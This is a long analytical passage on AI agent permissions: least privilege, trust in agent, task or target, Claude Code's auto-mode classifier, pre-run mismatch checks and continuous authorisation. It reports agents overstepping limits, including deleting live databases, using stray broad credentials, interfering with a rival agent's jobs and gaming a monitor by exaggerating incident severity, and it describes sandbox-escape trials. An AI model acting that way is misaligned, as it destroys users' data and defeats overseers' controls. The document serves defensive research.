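The rows come from tests with different models and selections of tasks, so the drop from 76.3% to 60.8% doesn't show that Progent got worse. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed the same number of ordinary tasks as Progent in that comparison. The difference between Progent and CaMeL is more informative because both were tested on the same tasks. CaMeL gave better protection but completed half as many tasks as Progent.

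The last row may be the most relevant to current agents. Both 2026 models resisted the attack without help, so the gateway had little left to prevent, and it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The result is rough because it comes from only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, which AgentDojo does not measure.

In the shop, Progent would probably read "Reset the test database" and the project's notes, then allow deletions only on server A. A command that named B would fail. But if the notes wrongly called B the test server, Progent would write that mistake into the policy. A rule that checks arguments also has nothing to check in a command without them, such as the one that emptied the current database in Kaya and colleagues' Valkey tests.

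### Can written instructions replace enforced limits?

All of this takes work, and it would be easier to tell the agent its limits and rely on it to respect them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill measured how well agents stay within what a user has asked for. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting there from the user's account would go beyond the request.

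Every task had an acceptable way to finish, and the researchers left the unauthorised action technically possible. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered a warning. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and its verdicts on unauthorised actions matched a human annotator's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

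Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%. On matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an inconvenient approved procedure (23.5%), than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

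Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. But in 68% of the runs with both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent asked its first question only after the first unauthorised action.

The 19.2% comes from tasks that the researchers built from known failures and deliberately added pressure to, so it does not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. The tasks also did not state the forbidden action, so the study shows that agents often miss a limit that a person would infer, but not how they treat a written one. It had no comparison group with enforced limits.

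Kanchi tested two agents that prepared separate software releases on a shared platform. Each had an explicit written record of the jobs it was responsible for, but the platform let either agent cancel the other's jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's work in all 52 runs where its reward depended on beating that agent and its list of options included the interfering action and stated what the agent would gain from it. When the action was not on the list, none of the three models tested took it, although the tool was still available.

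Few coding agents have a rival they are supposed to beat, so this temptation was unusually strong. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, resisted it in all 100 of their runs across both of Kanchi's simulated settings. That is encouraging, but most of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope. An agent that stays within its limits to avoid harm may exceed them when it believes it is deleting only test data.

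Kanchi then added a monitor that blocked any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. The test used a queue of security incidents, each with a deadline. Without the monitor, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. The monitor reduced both numbers to zero. It blocked interference by design, so the drop in missed deadlines is the more meaningful result.

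The monitor still allowed one kind of harm, in which an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to jump the queue. It allowed this because the agent was acting on its own resource. A rule that confines the shop's agent to server A has the same gap, because it doesn't limit what the agent does to A.

A written instruction to use as little privilege as possible also has limited effect. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a choice between narrow and broad tools, any of which could do the job. Unnecessary use of broad tools ranged from under 10% of cases for the best models to 64.9% for a small open one. Failed attempts made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in 5 of 544 cases, after one failed attempt in 13 more, and after two in another 35.

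Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer narrow tools and retry them before escalating reduced unnecessary use of broader ones, but less so once tools began to fail. They tested only small Qwen models, and stronger models may follow the instruction better. Still, the pattern resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent looked for another token after a credential problem. Giving an agent a narrow credential may not protect anything if it can also reach a broad one.

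Training seems to work better than instructions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid unnecessary authority, which reduced such errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. They still conclude that training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

Written limits can help an automated reviewer as well as the agent. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that the reviewers in three widely used coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions when they had only the user's original request. The reviewers did better when they were also told explicitly what the agent was authorized to do.

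Writing the limits down is therefore worth the few minutes it takes, especially those that credentials can't enforce, such as "delete only the invented customers". But a limit that protects production should not depend on the agent choosing to follow it.

### Why do agents still have broad permissions?

Security specialists mostly agree that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Excessive Agency" among the risks of applications built on language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes the entry as treating persistent excess privilege as a defining failure of deployed agents.

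Companies appear to agree too, but often don't act on it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking. While 84% claimed to see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

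Most survey respondents said that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than named any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells network separation, told Zorz that organisations postpone restrictions until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if customers worry about this, and respondents may not know how their agents are configured. Still, Nandakumara's explanation is consistent with the broad allow rules that Claude Code users write for themselves.

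Least privilege is hard to apply partly because nobody can say in advance everything a task will need. Noyan measured this with 600 invented office tasks and 15 types of permission, weighting the riskier types more heavily. Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small model that predicted each task's needs removed 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks then lost at least one permission they required. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced this to 11%, but gave unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small one. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks and grant permissions with at least 90% precision, and no version achieved this.

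Operators can also find out by trial which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method's purpose is to expose malicious instructions in code projects, but a team could use it on routine jobs in staging.

However, a team worried about mismatches can often avoid the prediction problem. The shop's developer may not know which commands a reset will involve, but does know that none of them should touch server B, and can therefore give the agent an account with full access to A and none to B. This is more authority than the task strictly requires, but the excess is confined to data the shop can replace, at least until somebody starts using A for something else.

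The platform may not offer a narrow enough credential, as seems to have happened at Railway. Kanchi considers this normal, because an account that runs software builds can often cancel any job in a project, even when the task involves only one set of jobs. Since no organisation rewrites its access policies for every task, Kanchi concludes that least privilege at the level of individual tasks "is not achievable at scale".

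A company could get around this by putting a check like Kanchi's own monitor between its agents and any platform with overly broad tokens. The monitor left the platform's permissions as they were and checked each action against a record of assignments, with no additional model calls or delay. The check would have to hold the token, because an agent that held it could bypass the check. Progent has a related weakness when it runs as a separate go-between, because it cannot control tools built into the agent. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes enforcement in the core of the operating system, with the agent running in a compartment connected only to the functions its task needs.

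Strict limits may also backfire if users who are constantly refused respond by granting wider access. None of these studies followed users to see whether this happens, but it seems plausible. If Noyan's system blocked one task in five, many users would look for a way to switch it off, just as people tired of approval prompts start to click through them.

The number of refusals depends heavily on how well the limits fit the task. Hagverdiyev's tokens blocked no legitimate requests, and Progent lowered the task completion rate by about three percentage points. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* was much more disruptive because it could not recognise new but legitimate recipients. A limit based on environment should cause few refusals during ordinary staging work, since that work rarely needs access to production.

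Agents also react to refusals. After one of Hagverdiyev's tokens blocked a request, the models' next step was safe in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the token. None of those next steps did harm, but the models had no broader credential to use. An agent on a developer's laptop may have one, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that repeated failures make some agents more likely to use it. An operator who narrows the agent's own account should therefore remove the old credentials at the same time, including those saved by other programs.

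## Should trust attach to the agent, the task or the target?

An operator who gives an agent an account with narrow permissions still has to decide what the agent may do there without asking. Suppose the shop's agent is about to delete a table on server A. The developer might let it go ahead because the agent has been reliable for months, because the developer asked for a reset, or because A holds only invented orders. These reasons attach trust to the agent, the task and the target respectively. Trust here means only willingness to let an action run without a person's approval.

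### Trusting the agent

Employers already give new employees little authority and extend it as they do good work. Attaching trust to the agent works the same way. It is simple to run because the operator keeps one record for each agent and doesn't have to classify every database or interpret every request. The record can also show habits that a list of permissions doesn't capture, such as whether the agent asks when an instruction is unclear.

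The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) gives agents four ranks. An Intern can only read and report. A Junior proposes actions for a person to approve, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal works independently within its domain. Promotion to Senior requires at least four weeks as a Junior and more than 95% accuracy. Promotion to Principal requires eight weeks as a Senior and more than 99% accuracy. An agent also needs a record free of critical incidents, and a significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. The framework separately limits which resources each agent can reach.

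*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the company's open-source governance software, which gives each agent a trust score out of 1,000. New agents start in a read-only sandbox. By default, a score of 400 gives an agent the standard tools within its assigned scope, and 900 gives it full system access, including the power to change policies. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning it. If more than 1% of an agent's actions break policy, the software restricts the agent until it recovers. Operators can change these thresholds and require two human approvals for particular actions, such as deletions.

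Many people trust agents on much less evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. He explained that "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". He also warned that failures may be so rare that people stop preparing for them, even though a single one could be catastrophic.

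A short record without destructive errors is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a destructive error on each task, independent of the others. It has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 tasks without one, and a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000. An operator would need to see about 3,000 tasks without a destructive error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

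An agent with that 0.1% error rate could also meet both 99% standards above. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an overall accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors.

An agent's record may be unreliable if it consists of human approvals. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that started an agent as an Intern and then promoted it to Junior. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes, which the team took as grounds for confidence. That confidence may well have been justified, but the approval rate would also have been high if people had approved everything by reflex.

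Even a long and accurate record can mislead if the agent earned it somewhere else. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks before it deleted real mail. PocketOS had chosen a popular editor and a well-regarded model, a combination that Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls "effectively an industry standard". In both cases the agent's reputation was evidence of how often it made mistakes, but not of how much damage a mistake would do on the new system.

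### Trusting the task

If trust attaches to the task, an agent has no standing authority and may do only what the user asked for and whatever that requires. Even a very reliable agent should not cancel an order unless someone asked it to, and a newer agent can reasonably do something drastic if the user has clearly requested it. The permission ends with the task, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

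Progent attaches trust to the task by turning a user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. Claude Code's auto mode does this less formally, by checking whether the user authorised each action. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A check of the target alone might have missed the problem, since the agent was working on the right account.

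A reviewer that ignores the task also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version tested, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Tasks become harder to trace when one agent starts another to delegate work. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while it is still clear that an agent wrote them.

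The main weakness of trusting the task is that the agent can carry out an approved task on the wrong target. The user who said "cancel my job" wanted a job cancelled, but the agent chose one because its name was similar. Alexey Grigorev wanted duplicate servers removed, but Claude Code's command destroyed the live course platform. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a name such as "job abc123" in a list or made it up, because it doesn't receive the results of earlier commands.

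Sometimes the user names the target but is wrong about what it is. For example, the shop's developer might ask for a reset of server A without realizing that customers have started to use it. Checking the task would not reveal this mistake.

### Trusting the target

The remaining option is to attach trust to the target, based on what could be lost and who owns it. An agent could then do almost anything to a database that a script can rebuild in a minute, but very little to one that customers depend on, regardless of the agent's record or how clear the request is. This fits the mismatch problem best, because moving from staging to production changes what could be lost. The operator also doesn't need to predict every command the agent might use.

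Anthropic used similar reasoning when it graded the harm in Claude Code sessions. It scored overwriting a scratch file 0 out of 10 and leaking a company's entire source code 10. It used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which makes sense because a person can explicitly request something disastrous.

Whether an agent created something can sometimes indicate how valuable it is. In auto mode, an agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. Anthropic has the classifier block it from deleting most other things that store data, such as databases, unless the agent created them in that session or the user named them. This is a sensible rule of thumb because other people are unlikely to depend on something an agent made ten minutes ago. The rule works less well for things that last, because other people may start to use them.

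Trusting a target also can't mean allowing every action on it. A coding agent works in its project's repository all day, but a force-push can overwrite history that colleagues rely on. The Supabase developer wanted the agent to change a live database, and one of the agent's commands emptied all 22 tables. Zheng and colleagues point out that a team can usually undo an agent's change to source code because the repository keeps the old version, but nobody can simply undo a command sent to an industrial chemical process. An operator therefore has to decide which targets an agent may use and what it may do to each one.

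### Claude Code's list of trusted systems

Anthropic's auto mode is a working example of a target-based design because it has a list of trusted systems. By default, the list includes only the folder where the agent is working and the current repository's remotes, which are copies of the repository on other servers. Everything else counts as external, including a company's own storage and internal services, until somebody adds it to the list.

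Only remotes that were already set up when the session began count as trusted. If the agent adds a new one or redirects an old one, Anthropic treats the new destination as external. Otherwise an agent could make any server trusted by calling it a copy of the project.

The list can have 21 kinds of entry. Twelve describe the organisation and its setup, such as its cloud providers and how it manages secrets. Six name things to trust, including internal websites and storage. The other three name things that need extra protection, such as production hosts. People write the entries in ordinary prose, and Anthropic suggests they describe the infrastructure as they would to a new engineer.

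Listing a service as trusted allows an agent to send data to it. Anthropic says this permission does not cover destructive operations or the use of credentials on the same system. An agent may therefore upload a report to a trusted storage bucket, but the rule against mass deletion still applies there. This restriction addresses much of the risk of destructive actions on trusted targets.

The classifier then considers the user's request along with the other rules, in this order:

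1. A hard block always applies, even if the user asks for the action. The built-in one covers sending sensitive data to outsiders.
2. A soft block applies to actions such as production deployments, unless something later in the list lifts it.
3. A written exception can lift a soft block. For example, a company might allow deployments to staging.
4. A request can also lift a soft block if it directly and specifically describes what the agent is about to do.

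Whether a request authorizes an action depends on its wording. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" changes nothing because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the user has clearly given standing permission.

The design therefore bases trust on the target and the task, and very little on the agent's record. Auto mode doesn't work with some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it applies the same rules to all agents running on supported models, regardless of how many tasks they have completed.

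Either a written exception for the target or a specific request for the task is enough to lift a soft block. This respects the user's wishes, but it also lets a user lift it by mistake. If the shop's developer writes "drop the orders table on server A", the request names both the action and the object, and the classifier has no way to detect that the orders are now real.

The classifier is stricter when the target is unclear. A command to delete a folder may name the folder only through a variable, a placeholder that the computer fills in later. If the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains, Anthropic has the classifier block the deletion until the agent writes out the actual path or the user names it. This is a good rule that could also be useful for databases. When the shop's tests read a database address from a variable, `npm test` doesn't show where the deletions will happen.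 A developer can make auto mode send every such command to the classifier, but the command would still not contain the address.

Some entries also state facts that may stop being true. An example in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* permits deployments to staging because "staging is isolated from production and resets nightly". If a colleague later connects staging to the live payment service for a test, the entry remains in the settings file and the classifier still treats it as current.

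### What is a wrong label worth?

A rough calculation shows why the target matters so much. Suppose an agent makes a destructive error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. The error costs $50 to repair in a test copy and $500,000 in production, and having a person review a task costs $2. These numbers are invented, but the conclusions depend mostly on how far apart they are.

Without review, the expected loss per task is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost:

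- In the test copy: 1/1,000 × $50 = $0.05
- In production: 1/1,000 × $500,000 = $500

Reviewing a task in the test copy would cost $2 and save at most five cents. In production, even reviewers who caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, would save $68 per task. Review is worth the money there, but an expected loss of $432 would remain. Few tasks are worth that much, so the operator should also restrict the agent's access or make its mistakes less expensive.

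The harder case is a target labelled "test" that may really be production. Let *m* be the chance that the label is wrong, *e* the chance of a destructive error, *T* the loss in a test copy and *L* the loss in production. The expected loss per task is then

*e* × [(1 − *m*)*T* + *mL*]

If a review costs *c* and catches a share *r* of the errors, it pays for itself when

*r* × *e* × [(1 − *m*)*T* + *mL*] > *c*

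Solving for *m* gives

*m* > (*c*/(*re*) − *T*) / (*L* − *T*)

For a reviewer who catches every error (*r* = 1), the threshold is (2,000 − 50)/(500,000 − 50), or about 0.4%. For a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, it is (14,706 − 50)/499,950, or about 2.9%.

| Share of errors caught | Review at $2 pays if the chance of a wrong label is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 89% (auto mode in Anthropic's study) | 0.4% |
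| 13.6% (the paid testers) | 2.9% |
| 5% (the testers after 50 or more prompts) | 8.0% |

If developers are right about such labels 99 times in 100, as in the earlier example, the expected loss at *m* = 1% is $5.05 per task, about a hundred times the loss if the label were certain. A perfect reviewer would be worth paying $2 for, but one who caught 13.6% of errors would save only $0.69.

At that rate, it could be better to spend the money on fixing the cause. If separate credentials made it impossible for a staging agent to reach production by mistake, they would save about $5 per task, so a $500 setup would pay for itself after roughly 100 tasks.

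Automated review changes the result because it can be much cheaper. If a reviewer caught 89% of errors and cost less than about four cents a task, it would be worth using even when the target is definitely a test copy. This estimate ignores the time lost to wrong refusals.

The calculation also shows the limits of relying on a better agent. An agent that made a tenth as many errors would reduce the expected loss in production from $500 to $50. But a task in production would be as safe as one in the test copy only if the agent made no more than one destructive error in 10 million tasks. To be 95% confident of that from the agent's record alone, an operator would have to watch it complete about 30 million tasks without a destructive error.

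The calculation is probably too simple. It assumes that errors are equally likely in both environments and that a reviewer catches the same share of them whether or not the label is right. The 13.6% may be too high for an ordinary command on the wrong server. The calculation also uses only average losses, whereas a small shop might not survive a single $500,000 loss.

The most doubtful assumption is that harm requires the agent to make an error. When the developer asks for a reset of a mislabelled server, an agent that works perfectly destroys the live orders every time. The chance of a loss is then the chance that the label is wrong. A perfect review would be worth more than $2 if that chance exceeded 2/500,000, or 1 in 250,000. But a reviewer who believed the same label would approve the reset, so the review would be worth nothing.

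### Requiring all three to agree

Since each kind of trust fails in a different way, an operator could require all three. An action would run unattended only if the agent has earned that much independence, the user's task covers the action, and the target permits that kind of action. Otherwise, a person would decide whether to run it.

Each of the earlier counterexamples fails at least one of these tests. Yue's agent had a good record, but unattended deletion would not have been allowed in the real inbox. In the job cancellation example, the user asked the agent to cancel a job, but the agent had no evidence that the job it chose belonged to that user. A repository may be trusted, but a request to tidy up a code change doesn't authorize a force-push.

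The grants that Eide and Holt propose for robots in ARC already combine agent, task and target. Some tasks also have a ceiling, however good the robot's record. For example, a robot that physically assists people, such as by helping someone out of a chair, can go no higher than A2 on a scale from A0 to A5, and a person must supervise it live. A robot that learns from a whole fleet has the same ceiling unless its site approves each update.

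Collecting the evidence separately for each combination takes a lot of supervision. At 400 supervised hours per grant, as in the care-home example, a robot doing three classes of task at each of five similar sites would need 15 grants and 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time supervision. Software agents can complete tasks faster than robots, and their supervisors could share some of the evidence between similar systems. Even so, a strict version of the rule would discourage people from using agents for occasional work.

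The rule would also produce more interruptions. Suppose the agent's record, the task and the target each independently allow 95% of actions. Only about 86% of actions would then run unattended, and an agent that took 200 actions in a day would stop for approval nearly 30 times. Cuneo and colleagues ask teams to justify the delay, cost, complexity and new ways to fail that each control adds.

An operator can avoid much of this work by considering the target first. If the target really is disposable, the expected loss is five cents, which hardly justifies a detailed assessment of the agent and the task. Zheng and colleagues similarly allow a less capable agent more freedom within a tightly limited scope. The operator would then apply the full rule only where something valuable could be lost. However, this approach depends entirely on classifying the target correctly.

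Classifying targets is tedious, and a company may have thousands of them. Anthropic recommends starting the list in Claude Code with the source-control organisation and the most important internal services, and adding the rest "as blocks come up". This is practical, but it means people mostly update the list when a refusal annoys them. A system wrongly marked as safe causes no refusals, so nothing prompts anyone to check it again.

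Claude Code can also draft the entries from the project's files and the hosts, storage buckets and command names that appeared in recent sessions. The user must accept or reject the whole draft, but can edit the settings file later. Generating the entries this way saves time, but an agent's recent use of a system doesn't show that the system is safe to damage.

Until a company lists specific production hosts, auto mode applies its rules on sensitive remote systems to any host with "prod" or "production" in its name. This protects a server called `prod-orders` but wouldn't cover server A. According to Anthropic, once a company lists particular hosts, the rules apply only to those hosts. A company that forgets to list one of its four production servers could therefore remove a protection that server had before.

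It seems best to treat an unknown target as production until someone has a reason to think otherwise. In the example above, treating a test copy as production wastes about $2 per review, while the opposite mistake costs an expected $500 per task. However, if the default makes ordinary work too slow, people may add a broad entry that marks everything as trusted.

Even a complete list doesn't solve the problem of a misidentified target, because the three checks in the combined rule can easily depend on the same fact. If they were independent and each missed 10% of dangerous actions, only 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions would get past all three. The agent on server A has a good record of resetting test databases, the developer asks it to reset the test database, and A is listed as a test database. All three conditions permit the reset because they rely on the old description of A, and the agent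 deletes the live orders without asking anybody.

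## How can a mismatch be found before the agent acts?

In the shop, nobody had compared the old description of server A with the server itself. A short check before each run could compare what the developer approved with what the agent can reach and change, and stop the run if they differ.

### A check before each run

For the shop's reset agent, the check might look like this:

| Question | Approved record | Finding that should stop the run |
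|---|---|---|
| Which systems can the agent's machine reach? | Server A and the model's provider | A connection to B opens |
| What can the credentials on that machine change? | Tables on A | Any login that can also change B |
| Which server is the agent connected to? | The identifier noted when A was set up | A different identifier |
| Who is using that server? | Only developers | A connection from the shop's website, or an order from this morning |

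An ordinary script should run the check, because agents give unreliable answers about their surroundings. It should run on the agent's machine and under the agent's account, since the developer's laptop may have different connections and logins. The approved record should be somewhere the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, an agent that found a difference might try to fix it by changing the record to match the wrong server. If the script can't get an answer, it should treat that as a difference too.

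The network test is the simplest. The script tries to connect to B and to a public website, and both attempts should fail. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped expose the faulty connection in its security tests sooner. The script has to test the other machines the agent is allowed to use as well as its own, because the agent may reach B or the internet through one of them.

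Listing what a login may do is safer than trying a deletion to find out. Many databases can produce such a list, and MySQL does it with the `SHOW GRANTS` command. The script has to look for logins that the agent could find as well as those it was given. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, so a check of its assigned credentials would have found nothing wrong.

A server's name is weak proof of its identity because people can reuse names and redirect addresses. When someone first sets up a PostgreSQL database server, the software generates an identifier that is harder to confuse. But an exact replica has the same identifier as the original, so checking it would not have distinguished GitLab's primary server from its secondary.

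Only the last row of the table would catch the change on server A, because A keeps the same address, identifier and accounts after customers arrive. The label "staging" can't be tested directly, but it implies things that can be, such as having no recent orders. A developer can write down two or three of these, and if one turns out to be false, the label may no longer be accurate.

No published trial seems to show how many mismatches such a check would catch. The check would also cover only the moment when it ran. If it passes at 9:00 and a colleague lets customers in at 9:20, an agent that deletes the tables at 9:30 will delete those customers' orders. In PostgreSQL, a reset script can close most of the gap between check and deletion by locking the orders table, looking for recent orders and deleting the table only if there are none, all in one transaction. This works only if the agent has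 to use that script and can't send its own `DROP TABLE`.

### Letting the model try to get out

A script tests only the paths its author thought of, so in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations to let the model itself look for gaps before a security test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

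Anthropic wants these trials to be long because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose a model finds a particular gap in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of finding it, while an evaluation of 2,000 runs would have an 86% chance. A model that is trying to escape should find gaps more often than one that is not, so the trials are more useful than this example suggests.

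The partners must also confirm that each exercise has a solution. This checks the task more than the environment, but the two are related because agents often look elsewhere when their target is offline.

Before giving an agent bypass mode in staging, a software team could ask it to list every system it can reach and every credential it can find, without using any of them. A single production address in the list would be reason enough to withhold bypass mode, though a list without one would not prove that the environment is isolated.

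### Baselines and drift

System administrators have compared approved and actual configurations for decades. The usual American reference is SP 800-128, a guide to configuration management from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2011. Its central idea is the baseline, a configuration that an organisation has formally reviewed and agreed on and may change only through a set procedure. An organisation following the guide plans how it will manage configurations, sets baselines, controls changes to them and monitors its systems for departures from them.

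Some infrastructure tools automate this monitoring. Terraform, for instance, can read the current settings of the servers it manages, compare them with its state file and list the differences. Even a simple comparison of Knight Capital's eight servers would have revealed the one with the old code.

These tools compare only what is in the record. If somebody creates a server by hand, Terraform does not normally detect it, because the server is not in its state file. Terraform also does not read the rows in a database, so Server A could go from invented orders to real ones without Terraform reporting a difference.

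A comparison does not help if the record is accurate but people are wrong about what it describes. In Alexey Grigorev's accident, the state file correctly listed the live platform, so a drift check might well have reported that everything matched.

A person can correct drift by changing the system back to match the record or by changing the record to match the system, and both carry risks. Changing the system can be destructive, since some settings can be changed only by deleting a resource and creating it again. Changing the record can turn an unnoticed mistake into the approved baseline.

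Some evidence suggests that approved environments should be checked again. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its simulated training environments for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems including misconfiguration, broken tasks and ways for a model to cheat. It then required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. The figure does not show how many had faulty isolation, and training environments differ from staging servers. But a specialist company was already monitoring these environments, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

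### When should permission lapse?

An operator can also make permission temporary, so that somebody has to check the environment again before renewing it. How much this helps depends on how often the agent does something dangerous. Suppose the shop's agent resets A every night and its permission lasts 30 days. If customers arrive on a random day, the chance that the permission comes up for renewal before the next reset is only 1 in 30. Usually, their orders will have been gone for days by the time anyone reviews the permission. Permission that expires after each reset would always force a review before the next one, but this would help only if renewal isn't automatic and the reviewer looks at A.

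The alternative is to end permission when something important changes. The autonomy certificates described earlier would work this way. Four events seem important enough to require a new decision in almost any organisation:

- **A new tool** can add actions that nobody considered when choosing the autonomy setting.
- **A new credential** can extend old actions to new systems.
- **A new model** may behave differently from the one that people tested.
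- **A move to production** raises the cost of every mistake.

The first three usually appear in the agent's configuration, where software can detect them. The move to production often happens elsewhere, as it did when the shop's colleague changed only the website, so the trigger for it has to be part of releasing the website. For example, the release software could refuse to connect a public page to any database on the list of staging systems. The colleague would then have to change A's entry, and that change could suspend the agent's permission.

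### Continuous authorisation

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that reconsiders an agent's permissions whenever the reasons for them change. It works as follows:

1. The agent's owner sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
2. Each piece of evidence about the agent, such as a test result, is stored with the conditions it depends on.
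3. The software checks whether the evidence is valid, meaning authentic and up to date, and separately whether it is applicable, meaning that its conditions hold now.
4. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims about the agent, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own".
5. The owner's policy converts the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which can be lower than the ceiling but never higher. (Authority here includes approval requirements, so it covers both the authority and the autonomy setting of earlier sections.)
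6. Whenever the current authority changes, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one. Each approved action carries the number under which the system approved it, and a gateway refuses any action whose number is out of date.

In symbols, a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The distinction between valid and applicable fits the mismatch problem well. Suppose the shop's agent passed 50 trial resets when A held only invented orders. After customers arrive, the results are still genuine, but they no longer justify an unattended reset. With most permission systems, nothing would have expired.

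The counter lets the gateway catch approvals that go out of date before they are used. In one of Shajari's examples, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The gateway then rejects the order, which needs a new decision.

An agent's autonomy level is part of its current authority. Shajari defines five levels for the trading example and does not propose them for other fields. These levels also differ from the A levels used at ExxonMobil and in ARC.

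| Level | What the trading agent may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose actions, but carry out none that have real consequences |
| A2 | Carry out such an action after a person or an equivalent outside check approves it |
| A3 | Act alone within set limits |
| A4 | Act alone and pass limited authority to other agents |

The autonomy level is only one of several limits on an agent. Others cover the value of an order, the accounts the agent may use, and whether it trades in a simulation, on paper or in the live market. An agent can therefore lose access to the live market and still be free to analyse shares.

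When an agent's model changes, the owner could suspend only the riskier permissions until new tests are complete, keep only those that the earlier evidence still supports, or keep all of them if that evidence explicitly covers the new version.

### What the tests of continuous authorisation showed

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and ran it against a simulated broker. In the most relevant test, the agent began at A3 with live orders of up to $10,000. The market then moved into conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered. The model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same, but the agent dropped to A1, its order limit fell to $1,000 and it lost access to the live market. The agent regained its authority when normal conditions returned.

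Other tests also gave the expected results. The gateway blocked an action approved under an old epoch before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority. Given the same evidence, an owner with a cautious policy dropped the agent to A1, while an owner with a different policy left it at A3 in the live market with a $5,000 limit.

These tests show that the prototype follows its own rules, but not that it prevents accidents, because the same person designed the system and the scenarios and did not compare the prototype with a simpler method such as short-lived permissions. Shajari, who has patent applications pending in this area, acknowledges both limits. The tests also supplied each change directly to the software, so they did not measure whether it would have detected the change by itself.

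A mismatch is difficult to catch because, as Shajari points out, a change that nobody observes leaves the old authority in force and the epoch number the same. On server A, the system would work only if somebody had listed "no live customers" as a condition of the evidence and something was watching for customers. A developer who takes those two steps could get much of the benefit from the simple script at the start of this section. The full system makes more sense for a company with many agents and interdependent permissions.

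If the gateway checks the epoch just before sending a command to a remote service, authority has less time to change unnoticed, but it still can. To prevent this, the service would have to compare the epoch numbers itself as it carries out the action. A hosting company such as Railway would have to build that check, and the prototype did not test it.

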